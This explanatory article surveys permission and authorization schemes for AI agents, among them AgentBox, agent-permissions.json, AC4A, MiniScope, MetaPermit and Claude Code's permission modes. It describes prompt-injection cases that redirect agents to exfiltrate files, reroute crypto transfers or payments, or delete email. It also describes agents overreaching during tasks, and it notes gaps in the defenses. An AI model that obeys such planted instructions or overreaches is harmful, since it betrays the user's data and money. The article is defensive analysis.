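Annotations can be useful if there is good reason to trust the server, for example because the same company runs both it and the client. The client can then skip the confirmation for read-only tools and warn the user before destructive ones. But according to the March post, most clients treat a server as trusted once someone has installed it. If Dana installs a malicious calendar server, her client will probably rely on its annotations too.

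A false annotation is much more dangerous when it makes a tool look safe. Dana sees an unnecessary prompt if a server wrongly marks a tool as destructive, but she may lose her only chance to stop the call if the server wrongly marks it as read-only. A client could therefore accept hints from unknown servers only when they make the client more cautious. Siri avoids this problem for intents that adopt a schema, because Apple classifies their side effects itself.

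Even accurate annotations describe only one tool at a time. `list_events` may change nothing, but an event's notes can contain injected instructions, and a tool from another server may let the agent carry them out. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code. The March post lists five proposals for new annotations or related features, some of which would help a client detect dangerous combinations of tools. An undated Model Context Protocol page about the group reviewing the proposals lists six.

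The post also distinguishes hints from contracts. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, the post recommends enforcing the limit elsewhere, such as in the software that runs the server.

### AgentBound's permissions

Many MCP servers run as ordinary programs with the same access to files and the network as the agent that starts them. One malicious server that Bühler and colleagues studied looks like a tool for Google Maps. When an agent asks it for details of a place, its code replaces Google's address with one it assembles from a list of character codes. The tool's name, description and parameters give no sign of the change.

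AgentBound consists of a manifest format, AgentManifest, and an enforcement engine, AgentBox. Like Android's manifest, AgentManifest lists kinds of access rather than individual actions. Its 17 permissions fall into five categories:

- **Files:** reading, writing and deleting.
- **System:** reading and changing environment variables (settings that often include passwords), and starting other programs.
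- **Network:** making outgoing connections and accepting incoming ones.
- **Peripherals:** using devices such as the camera or screen.
- **Other:** using the location, notifications or clipboard.

AgentBox starts each server with no privileges, and a server can receive only the kinds of access listed in its manifest. The researchers want developers to ship a manifest with each server, so that any agent using the server can apply the same limits.

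### The manifest of the Fetch server

Fetch is an MCP server that downloads web pages. Its manifest is very short:

```json
{
  "description": "MCP server allows fetching content from arbitrary websites.",
  "permissions": ["mcp.ac.network.client"]
}
```

The description helps people review the manifest. The single permission allows outgoing connections, but it doesn't specify which sites the server may contact.

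In the researchers' example, an agent writes documentation for a software project. It uses Fetch to look up a programming library on the web and another server, FileSystem, to read the project's code and write a README file. AgentBox handles Fetch like this:

1. The agent reads the manifest and asks for network access.
2. The user approves one address, the library's documentation site.
3. AgentBox creates a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and network settings, and installs Fetch in it.
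4. AgentBox looks up the site's IP address, adds it to the container's firewall and blocks all other outgoing traffic.
5. If the agent asks to give Fetch access to environment variables as well, AgentBox aborts the execution, because the manifest doesn't include that permission.

The user can narrow the access in the manifest but can't widen it. If a server only contacts one service, its developer can put that service's address in the manifest. The user must consent each time to choices that change between runs, such as the project folder.

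Suppose an attacker adds instructions to a tool's description, telling the model to blank every file after reading it and send the contents to the attacker's website. The model may obey, but FileSystem can only read the code, and the firewall stops Fetch from contacting the attacker's site. The README is less safe because the agent needs permission to write to it and so could blank it.

The firewall checks where a request goes, not what it contains. A URL can carry data, so the agent could still send the project's code to the documentation site, where an attacker who can see incoming requests could read it. Many websites also share an IP address with others on the same hosting service, and a firewall that checks only the IP address can't distinguish between them. A contract for the `fetch` action could reject URLs with extra data attached, but AgentManifest's network permission doesn't work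 at that level.

AgentBox installs the server's package before it turns on the firewall, so any code that runs during installation may be able to contact addresses the firewall would block. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that their design depends on Docker, Linux's isolation features, and the Python and Node.js software that runs the servers. An attacker who can exploit a flaw in Docker could bypass AgentBox.

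### Generating manifests from source code

A server's code shows which files and connections its tools can use, so software can estimate the permissions the server needs, much as Stowaway did for Android apps. Bühler and colleagues used language models to do this. For each server, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, with a reason for every permission. GPT-5 then compared the drafts with the code and produced a final version. Ordinary software rejected any permission that wasn't one of the 17.

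The researchers took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000, and could use 296 of them. In the generated manifests, 83.1% of servers needed outgoing connections, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% wrote files. So at least 57% needed both outgoing connections and file access. For these servers, much of the protection depends on which folders and addresses the user approves.

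The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% never replied. Seventeen developers accepted theirs, four rejected them, and four were still discussing them. The researchers report that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this figure covers only the 21 that were accepted or rejected, and the developers who replied may differ from those who didn't. One developer objected that the server needed no permission to read files because it only contacted online services. Another wanted the manifest to allow access to a few named environment variables instead of all of them, a limit that AgentBox can apply when the server starts.

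To check the generated manifests more closely, two of the researchers read the code of 48 servers and wrote manifests by hand. With 17 permissions for each server, they had 816 decisions to compare, and the generated manifests matched 787 of them, or about 96%. But most servers need only a few permissions, so even a blank manifest would probably have matched about 80%. A more informative result is that 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched the handwritten ones exactly.

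Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions the generated manifest left out, and six were unnecessary permissions it included. As with Dana's calendar contract, omissions are easier to notice than unnecessary permissions.

### Attacks that AgentBox blocked and missed

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBox on 15 malicious or vulnerable servers. They wrote one of the servers themselves to steal an SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers. Without AgentBox, the server read the key and sent it out. When AgentBox blocked only network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBox also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key.

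The other 14 servers came from two public collections. AgentBox stopped the attacks on eight of them, including the false Google Maps server and a weather server that used the same trick. Another server combined several attacks, and AgentBox stopped only those that needed files or connections outside the limits. It missed the attacks on the remaining five.

In one of the missed attacks, the description of a server that gives the time also includes an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a "privacy proxy". When the user asks for a transfer, the model calls a different server's wallet tool and enters the attacker's address as the recipient. The wallet server contacts the same service as usual, so AgentBox allows the transfer. A contract for the transfer action could allow only known recipients, but AgentManifest has no permission that covers recipients.

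Another missed attack hid database commands in the input to a WeChat server. The server needs its database, so AgentBox has to let it connect, and AgentBox can't distinguish a harmful command from an ordinary one.

These tests show what AgentBox can do with a suitable manifest and a cooperative user. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests by hand, and one tester approved the permissions. They didn't test whether ordinary users would choose the right folders and addresses. Their definition of the threat also excludes attacks that change only what the model says, because limits on files and connections can't prevent those.

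The protection adds little delay. In the researchers' measurements, AgentBox added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup, and then less than a millisecond on average to reading a file or fetching a page. Users may spend more time setting up the permissions than they lose to these delays.

### A permission file for websites

Websites, by contrast, receive agents they didn't install and can't put in a container. Many site owners now block everything that looks automated or make visitors solve puzzles. This stops abusive programs, but it also stops an agent that checks seat availability for someone or helps a blind person use a form.

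*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a site publish a file called `agent-permissions.json`. The file can apply to the whole site, or a page can link to its own version. Besides basic information such as the date of the last update, it can contain resource rules about parts of a page, action guidelines about behavior, and links to APIs, which let programs use the site's functions directly.

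Suppose Loose Leaf has a website as well as an app and doesn't want agents to press certain buttons, such as "Delete account". Its developers can give those buttons the label `no-agent` in the page's code and publish this resource rule:

```json
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": ".no-agent",
  "allowed": false
}
```

The selector identifies every element with that label, using the notation web designers use to style a page. When Dana's agent tries to click an element, the software that controls its browser compares the element with the rule. If they match, the software blocks the click before it reaches the page, without needing a model to interpret anything.

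Resource rules can also include conditions. A site could let an agent click "Post" at most ten times an hour, or follow links only after a person approves. Separate verbs cover reading, clicking, submitting a form and playing media.

Exact checks still depend on well-written rules. If Loose Leaf redesigns the page and someone forgets the label on "Delete account", the rule no longer covers that button. If an agent can submit a form without clicking its button, the site also needs a rule for `submit_form`. Each agent's software can count only its own clicks, so a thousand agents that all obey the hourly limit could together publish 10,000 posts in an hour.

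### Rules that need interpretation

A selector can't describe every kind of behavior a site may want to prevent. For these cases, the site writes an action guideline in ordinary language:

```json
{
  "directive": "MUST NOT",
  "description": "Impersonate an admin."
}
```

The button an agent clicks doesn't show whether it is impersonating someone. Suppose Dana asks her agent to answer a beginner's question on Loose Leaf, and the agent signs the reply "Tea Support". Some readers might take this for an official account, and others might see a harmless nickname. The agent's model has to decide whether the signature counts as impersonation, and it may classify the same signature differently on another day.

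Marro and colleagues' software puts these guidelines into the model's prompt, but they acknowledge that this can't guarantee the model will follow them. The model may also have read a post that argues against a guideline or claims to grant an exception.

A malicious site could use its guidelines to attack agents, for example by requiring them to enter the user's email address before they read anything. The researchers therefore advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text and to limit which parts can influence important actions. Dana's agent can let a site's guidelines restrict what it does there, but it shouldn't treat them as permission to disclose her data.

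### Why an agent would obey

Marro and colleagues left enforcement out of the standard because small sites may not be able to afford it, methods of detecting bots will keep changing, and a format that covers only permissions is easier to keep stable. A site can still add its own enforcement and block only the agents that break its published rules.

A site can detect only some violations. Loose Leaf can detect that one account has published 50 posts in an hour. But if a rule requires a person to approve each click, the site can't check compliance, because it receives the same click whether or not anyone approved it.

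AgentBox and a browser that checks resource rules can both block an action with ordinary code. AgentBox runs on the user's computer and protects that user, who has little reason to switch it off. The browser check also runs on the agent's side, but it protects the website. An agent's developer can remove it, and a user in a hurry may want it removed.

The researchers took the idea from robots.txt, a text file that sites have used since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, though nothing forces a crawler to obey it. They say the major search engines have consistently obeyed it, while programs that collect as much data as possible often ignore it. They conclude that such a file works when both sides benefit from following it.

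Agents have some reason to follow the rules, because sites are less likely to block those that do. Marro and colleagues hope that the makers of common agent software will turn the checks on by default, so that breaking the rules takes a deliberate decision. They expect the file to suit shops, booking services and document libraries better than sites that depend on advertising, which can lose money even when an agent follows the rules.

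An agent works for a user whose wishes may conflict with the site's. If Dana wants the last table at a restaurant whose file forbids automated booking, an agent that obeys the file can't book it for her. A search engine, by contrast, can usually skip one page without its users noticing.

The researchers built two prototypes. One is a Python library that checks resource rules before the browser acts. The other crawls a site and turns plain instructions, such as "don't let agents register an account", into a permission file. These prototypes suggest that the file is practical to write and read. The paper doesn't measure how often models follow the action guidelines or report how many sites or agents use the file.

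Marro and colleagues recommend that agents use a site's API, if it has one, instead of clicking through pages. The API can be an MCP server that the site runs. Loose Leaf could then reject an account's eleventh post in an hour and offer no action for deleting an account. These limits would apply to every agent that used the API, including one that had never read the permission file. Loose Leaf would have to enforce the same limits on its web pages to stop agents from getting around them there.

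## Permissions written for one user or one task

An app's developer writes one declaration for all users. Loose Leaf offers the same photo-deletion action to Dana, who wants to clear out old pictures, and to her sister, who never wants an agent to delete anything. The action is also available whether Dana has asked for a deletion or only for a summary of her feed. To narrow the declared actions to one user and one task, someone or something has to decide what the narrower permission should be, and the system needs a way to enforce it.

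### Permissions over a tree of resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a framework mainly for enforcing permissions. Its permissions cover resources, such as the days in a calendar, rather than the operations an agent uses to reach them, so the same permission applies whether the agent calls the calendar's API or opens its web page.

Each application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days, so `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` means the events on 15 October 2026. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means the events in every January. A permission combines a description like these with an action. The actions in the paper's calendar are read, create, and write, where write covers both changing and deleting. Permission for a year includes all its months and days.

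The application's developers also write two functions. The permission function takes a proposed call, including its parameters, and returns the permissions it needs. The difference function compares a need with a grant and returns the part that the grant doesn't cover. AC4A intercepts the call, starts with the need N, and works through the user's grants h₁ to hₖ for the same action:

R₀ = {N}

Rᵢ = ⋃ diff(r, hᵢ), for every r in Rᵢ₋₁

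AC4A allows the call only if nothing is left in Rₖ. Suppose a call reads events from 1 January to 15 February and the user has granted January. The first half of February remains in Rₖ, so AC4A blocks the call until the user grants that too. If a call needs several actions, AC4A checks each one separately, so permission to read doesn't allow the agent to delete.

### Creating an event without reading the calendar

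Sharma and Grossman begin with the problem that an agent asked to create one event usually gets the whole calendar. Suppose Dana wants an agent to add a dentist's appointment at 10:00 on 15 December. With AC4A, she could grant only this:

```
Year(2026)::Month(December)::Day(15), create
```

If the calendar's developers have written the permission function correctly, AC4A handles the agent's calls as follows:

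| Proposed call | Permission it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create an event on 15 December | Create, 15 December | Allowed |
| Create an event on 16 December | Create, 16 December | Blocked |
| List the events on 15 December | Read, 15 December | Blocked |
| Move or delete an event on 15 December | Write, 15 December | Blocked |

To limit the agent to the morning, the calendar would need a tree that includes hours or uses time intervals.

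Under the narrow permission, the agent can't read the calendar to check whether 10:00 is free, so it might book the dentist on top of another appointment. Dana can check the time herself or let the agent read that day's events, which would expose it to any instructions an attacker has planted in them.

For web pages, AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of the page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A places a dark box marked with an X over every listed part the agent has no permission for. Parts that the file doesn't list stay visible, so a forgotten entry leaves private information exposed.

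The paper's sample file for Outlook Calendar doesn't fit Dana's permission well. It requires an agent to have create permission for every year before using the "New event" button, and write permission for the chosen date before using "Save". If the file is taken literally, the agent would need much more access on the web page than through the API, including permission to change or delete other events on 15 December.

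### The dashboard

AC4A's prototype has a dashboard where Dana can create, view and remove permissions. She picks a resource from the tree, fills in the values and chooses an action. She can also describe the permission in ordinary language, have a model translate it, and check the result before it takes effect. When AC4A blocks a call, the dashboard shows which part of the required permission is still missing. A log records every change and every decision.

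The user can choose how the agent responds to a blocked call:

- **Ask:** the agent asks the user for the missing permission.
- **Skip:** it looks for a way around the restricted resource or asks how to proceed.
- **Infer:** a model drafts the missing permission, and the user has to approve it.
- **YOLO:** a model drafts the permission and activates it without approval.

Sharma and Grossman call the last mode "not secure at all" except for its log, because a prompt injection could influence the model that writes the permissions.

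Permissions remain active until Dana removes them. If she grants write access to 15 December so the agent can move one meeting, a week later the agent could still use that access to delete another meeting on that day. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call and maintaining least privilege over a permission's lifetime. AC4A authorizes each call but leaves the user to maintain least privilege. Overlapping grants make this harder. If Dana has granted access to both October and the whole of 2026, removing the October grant changes nothing because the 2026 grant still covers that month.

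### How Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A

AC4A's evaluation consists of two demonstrations. In the first, an agent could play tic-tac-toe but needed permission to read or delete the history of earlier games. In the second, the agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The user allowed it to read the calendar for June 2026, and AC4A blocked it from reading July and from adding an event on 29 June. The agent needed separate permissions to search for flights, book flight DL 1847 and read the credit card. The same permissions worked through both the API and the browser.

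The demonstrations show that the mechanism can work, but the researchers often triggered the forbidden requests themselves. They didn't test a calendar permission that allows creating events but not reading them, or measure how many tasks agents completed, how often the mappings were wrong or how much work the permissions took.

The check is deterministic, but its result depends on the mappings, which Sharma and Grossman consider the framework's biggest practical limitation. Their sample permission function for a calendar chooses the action from words in the operation's name. It treats "create" and "add" as creating, "update" and "edit" as writing, and everything else as reading. If the calendar had an operation called `delete_event`, the function would require only read permission. A mapping can also be too strict and block useful work. For web pages, someone has to update the configuration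 whenever the site's design changes.

AC4A also can't easily express a limit such as "only purchases under $200", because its permissions can't compare values. It only enforces the permissions it receives, so someone still has to choose them well.

### When users write the policy

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

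Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions first, and 44 people decided only on those it passed to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. In the third, 35 people wrote a policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

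| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, participants with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

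Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled very little in advance. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because someone approved them at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The categories were part of the problem, because a "never" rule for spending would also have blocked the airport ride the task required. However, every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing the task required. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it, though they couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that all of those actions would be overreach.

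It is less clear why they later accepted 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. They saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so the two figures are hard to compare. The study was also a short simulation with no real money or private data at stake. Yan added participants to the own-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar for the 94 people from the original sample.

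A user writing rules in advance can permit too much with a broad "allow" or block useful work with "never". In the study, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. Ordinary code can enforce "allow" and "never", while "ask" leaves the decision to the user when the prompt appears.

A real system also has to identify which tools spend money or delete things. In the study, Yan assigned these labels by hand. When a model assigned them in a separate test, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but the rule then wrongly interrupted 7% of the allowed tools, mostly with unnecessary prompts. A deterministic rule can't correct a wrong label that the model assigned with confidence.

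### When a system predicts the user's choice

If people keep answering "ask", software might learn to decide for them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries this for access to personal data. The researchers asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to choose which data it could share in scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. Each participant's choices were fairly consistent within a context and often resembled other people's.

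The system combines two methods to predict a person's permission decisions. A language model reads a few of the person's earlier decisions, and a second method, similar to those that recommend films, uses the choices of people with similar preferences. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, but this left some decisions unmade. Without any history from the user, accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier queries improved it by 10.8%.

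The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If all three figures describe the same decisions, about 70% of those decisions had the same correct answer, and a program that always gave that answer would be right that often. The system would make about 15 errors in 100 decisions. If the more common answer was "share", which seems likely, it would withhold data the user was willing to share in about ten of those errors and share data the user wanted to keep private in about five.

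A perfect prediction would match the user's choice even if the task didn't require it. Yan's participants also sometimes contradicted themselves. When asked to approve an overreaching action that they had earlier said the agent should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. A system that learns from such answers needs a way to choose which of the two decisions to copy.

Here the prediction is the decision, so no fixed rule catches a mistake. Wu and colleagues plan to keep the predictor outside the agent's model and give the model no direct access to it. This makes the predictor harder to manipulate, but its answers are still uncertain. The researchers leave enforcing those answers to other systems.

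### Deriving permissions from the agent's plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to choose OAuth scopes, the permissions a service such as Gmail offers when someone connects another company's app to their account. Each scope allows a fixed set of operations, but 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one scope, so MiniScope has to choose which scope to use.

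1. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope finds the scopes that allow all those calls at the lowest total cost. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.
3. It asks the user to approve any new scope once, for this session or permanently. The user can also refuse.
4. It checks every call against the approved scopes and adds the user's credentials, which the agent never sees.

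The second step is an optimization problem. Let xᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't:

minimize Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

subject to: for every planned call, xᵥ = 1 for at least one scope v that allows it

Scopes the user has already granted stay at 1, and the algorithm adds as little as possible to them.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email. MiniScope first requests read-only access. The email contains a planted instruction to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then requests permission to send and delete messages, and the user refuses. The attack fails, but the agent doesn't send the reply either. A less attentive user might approve the request because they expected the agent to ask for permission to send.

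The algorithm minimizes access for the plan, even if the plan does more than the task requires, like the one that downloads a year of events to move one meeting. It also allows any call within an approved scope, so an agent permitted to email Dana's dentist can also email an attacker.

MiniScope can choose only from the scopes a service offers. *OAuthHub* (2026) found that Google's scopes are often too coarse. For example, a Slack add-on for Google Drive requests permission to view, edit, create and delete all of a user's files, although it needs only to create files or change who can see them.

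### What MiniScope saves and costs

Zhu and colleagues compared their algorithm, MiniScope, with language models that chose the scopes themselves. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same scopes as MiniScope for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%, though newer models may do better. GPT-5's scopes allowed 3–12% more operations on average than MiniScope's, depending on the type of task. In tasks that used several apps, one open model's scopes allowed more than twice as many operations as MiniScope's. Some models also chose scopes that were too narrow for the agent to finish its task.

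In these figures, MiniScope's answer is correct by definition. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the lowest-scoring answer is unique. The default score also counts only how many operations a scope allows, so ten ways of reading a calendar score the same as ten ways of deleting from it.

Even so, the algorithm found excess access in commercial products. At the time of the study, ChatGPT's Google Calendar connection requested access to 12 operations, but its advertised features needed only five. The connection was presented as read-only, yet its permissions allowed it to change and delete events.

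MiniScope added 1–6% to the time agents needed, or up to 7% according to the paper's introduction. For tasks across several apps, requests averaged about 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when a model chose the scopes. Having a model choose them also cost an estimated $0.063 per request.

The bigger drawback is how often the user has to confirm requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18–60% of them, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Language models generated the requests, so we don't know how often real people would see a prompt. The solver and the check on each call are deterministic, but the user can still allow too much by mistakenly approving a prompt, or stop the task by mistakenly refusing one.

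### Five questions and fixed rules

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer five multiple-choice questions before each tool call. Ordinary software then applies fixed rules to the answers, without needing approval from the user.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes, no |
| Is the request clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
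| How risky is it? | High, low |
| Does the tool serve the request? | Directly, as a necessary step, as optional support, no |
| Do the parameters fit the request? | Yes, no |

The software blocks a call if the user doesn't want an action, the request is incomprehensible, or the tool or parameters don't fit. Otherwise, it allows low-risk calls, and it allows high-risk calls if the request is clear and the tool is necessary. It blocks all other calls, including those for which the model returns an invalid answer.

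Suppose a user asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but a note in the transaction list contains an instruction to pay Eve instead. Both payments use the same tool, so a list of allowed tools can't distinguish them. MetaPermit's model should classify Eve as not fitting the request, and the rules then block the payment. The software returns the reason for the block, so the agent can try again with Bob's account.

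Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on 7,545 prompt-injection cases with each of two models. With Qwen3-235B, the attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases without protection and in none with it. With MiniMax-M2.7, the official success rate fell from 2.9% to 0.08%, or six cases. The researchers examined all six and found that no harmful call had run.

The protection blocked a lot of useful work. Qwen3-235B completed 62.4% of the users' tasks without MetaPermit and 50.1% with it. The drop was much larger in open-ended tasks, from 45.1% to 9.3% in shopping and from 69.1% to 19.2% on GitHub. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also let attacks through in 1.5% of all cases and 5.8% of banking cases.

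The rules always give the same verdict for the same five answers, but the model doesn't always give the same answers. When the researchers repeated 50 queries 20 times each, all five answers stayed the same for only 6% of the queries. Different answers can lead to the same verdict, so the verdict stayed the same for 42%. When a model chose directly between allowing and blocking, its choice stayed the same for 32%.

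Each new check also requires another model call. The researchers don't report the delay or the price, and they list reducing both as future work.

### Does a model-written policy move trust back to a model?

If a model writes the policy or supplies the facts behind it, an attacker may try to mislead that model as well as the agent. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to systems that use a second model to write policies. Even a specially trained model can make mistakes or be misled by a new kind of attack, and telling it to follow least privilege doesn't guarantee that it will.

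One defense is to have a model finish writing the policy before the agent reads any untrusted content. Suppose Dana asks an agent to move her nine o'clock meeting. A model that sees only her request and the list of tools writes a policy that allows `list_events` and `move_event` for today. Software then locks the policy, so a malicious invitation that the agent reads later can't widen it.

Sharma and Grossman describe a system, Conseca, that works this way. Its policy-writing model receives only trusted information, and a deterministic check applies the policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a similar system for coding agents. A model predicts what access the task needs before it receives any project text or tool output. Software turns this prediction into a limit on access for the whole task, and any helper agent's access must fall within that limit.

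MetaPermit fixes its rules in advance, but its model answers the five questions during the task. The prompt that Ma and colleagues published includes earlier tool results and has the model give all five answers at once, even though they say retrieved content can't affect the first two answers because these depend only on the user's request.

They also attacked that model directly, giving it 95 malicious calls along with planted text that revealed the rules and dictated the answers. The rules blocked all 95, mainly because the model still answered that the tools and parameters didn't fit. The planted text changed the risk answer from high to low in 16.8% of the calls. The first two answers changed in 2.1% and 1.1% of the calls, which could be ordinary variation between runs.

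Finalizing a policy early protects it from text that arrives later, but not from the model's own mistakes. If the model includes `delete_event` unnecessarily, the planted invitation can still get the agent to call it. If the model leaves out `list_events`, the agent can't find the meeting.

The user's request may not be entirely trustworthy either, since people often paste emails and web pages into it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt can lead to a broader permission than the user intended, and that even without manipulation, a request may be ambiguous.

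The permissions for some requests can't be narrowed in advance. If Dana says "Do what Lisa asks in her email", no one can tell which actions the task needs before reading the email. A policy written beforehand must either allow a wide range of actions or leave out some that the task needs. According to Ma and colleagues, Progent, another system with model-written policies, can tighten a policy during the task but needs the user's approval to expand it. Lisa's email could then prompt a request for more access, and Dana would have to decide whether the instructions behind it came from Lisa or from someone who had tampered with her message.

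## What a fixed list costs in flexibility, seen in coding agents

Programmers often give agents requests as open-ended as "Do what Lisa asks in her email". An agent fixing a bug may have to search the project, install a library, edit a dozen files and run the program several times, and nobody can list those steps before reading the code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore has a tool called Bash, which runs terminal commands. The declared action is only a name and a piece of text, but it can rename a file, query a database, publish a website or erase a disk.

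If a list includes Bash, it permits almost everything a computer can do, but leaving Bash out excludes much of what programmers want an agent for. Anthropic's compromise is to let users write rules about the commands run in Bash.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

A developer who works on Loose Leaf's website might give Claude Code these rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git log *)"],
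    "ask":   ["Bash(git commit *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

The asterisk stands for any text. The agent can run the website's tests and read the project's history without asking. It must ask before recording a new version of the code, and Claude Code blocks commands that begin with `git push`, which sends recorded versions to a server.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If the developer denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers commands for Amazon's cloud services, a rule allowing `aws s3 ls` has no effect. This makes the deny list easy to audit, because no allow rule can create an exception. But the developer can't use these rules to forbid every AWS command except one.

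In Claude Code, a deny rule for a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context, while a narrower deny rule leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. Claude Code itself enforces these rules, whereas written guidance only influences what the model tries to do, as with Apple's app skills.

If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. Anthropic offers six:

- **Manual** asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access, but runs many read-only commands without asking.
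- **acceptEdits** also lets the agent edit files in the project folder, and copy, move or delete them there.
- **plan** lets the agent investigate and propose changes, and normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan.
- **auto** has a second model review actions in place of the user.
- **dontAsk** denies any call that would otherwise lead to a prompt.
- **bypassPermissions** skips nearly all prompts and safety checks, although deny rules still apply.

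`dontAsk` is the mode most like Dana's calendar contract, because it blocks nearly everything the developer hasn't approved in advance. Anthropic recommends it for automated jobs with nobody present to answer a prompt. For interactive sessions, auto mode replaced Manual as the default in 2026, first on most subscription plans and then on all of them.

### What "run the tests" can do

Suppose the developer asks Claude Code to fix the brewing timer on Loose Leaf's website. The agent changes some code and proposes running `npm test`, which runs the website's automated tests. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the command and offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". If the developer chooses it, Claude Code saves an allow rule for future sessions in the project.

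`npm test` runs whatever the developers have put under "test" in the project's configuration, so the command doesn't show what the tests do. One test might post a photo and check that it appears in the feed. Another might empty the photo table so that the next test starts clean, which is normal with a test database. But if someone has copied the wrong database address into the settings, that test empties the table that holds Dana's photos, and the command still matches the rule.

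The tests also change, because writing new ones is part of the agent's job. Next month the same rule may let the agent run code that didn't exist when the developer approved the rule. Apple's declared actions can hide side effects too, but an app's developers write each action for a particular purpose and ship it with the app.

Anthropic's permission rules match the text of a command. The company warns that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends sandboxing for limits that shouldn't depend on how the command is written.

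### Coverage, precision and interruptions

Developers have to balance how many tasks the permissions cover, how finely they separate one action from another, and how often the agent interrupts the user. Claude Code's settings make different compromises:

| Setup | Tasks covered | How it separates actions | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode, no saved rules | Almost any, with approval | One command at a time | Frequent |
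| `dontAsk` with a short allow list | Only those the list can finish | By the text of the command | None |
| Manual mode with every shell command allowed | Almost any | Hardly at all | Few |
| Sandbox | Those that stay within its limits | By folder and network address | Mostly at the limits |
| Auto mode | Most | By a model's judgment | Few |

With a short list, the agent might find the fault in the brewing timer but be unable to install the library that fixes it. The developer could add a rule for that library, and then another for the next task. Each new rule widens the list for every later session, including those that don't need it.

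Many users choose broad rules instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active terminal users had created an allow rule for shell commands by June. The figure for rules that allow any command is 5%, and another 43% is given for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these percentages cover all users or only those with rules, but broad rules were common either way. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.

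### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%. However, users don't approve everything the agent presents, since they rejected 39% of its plans.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention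 to each prompt as they see more of them.

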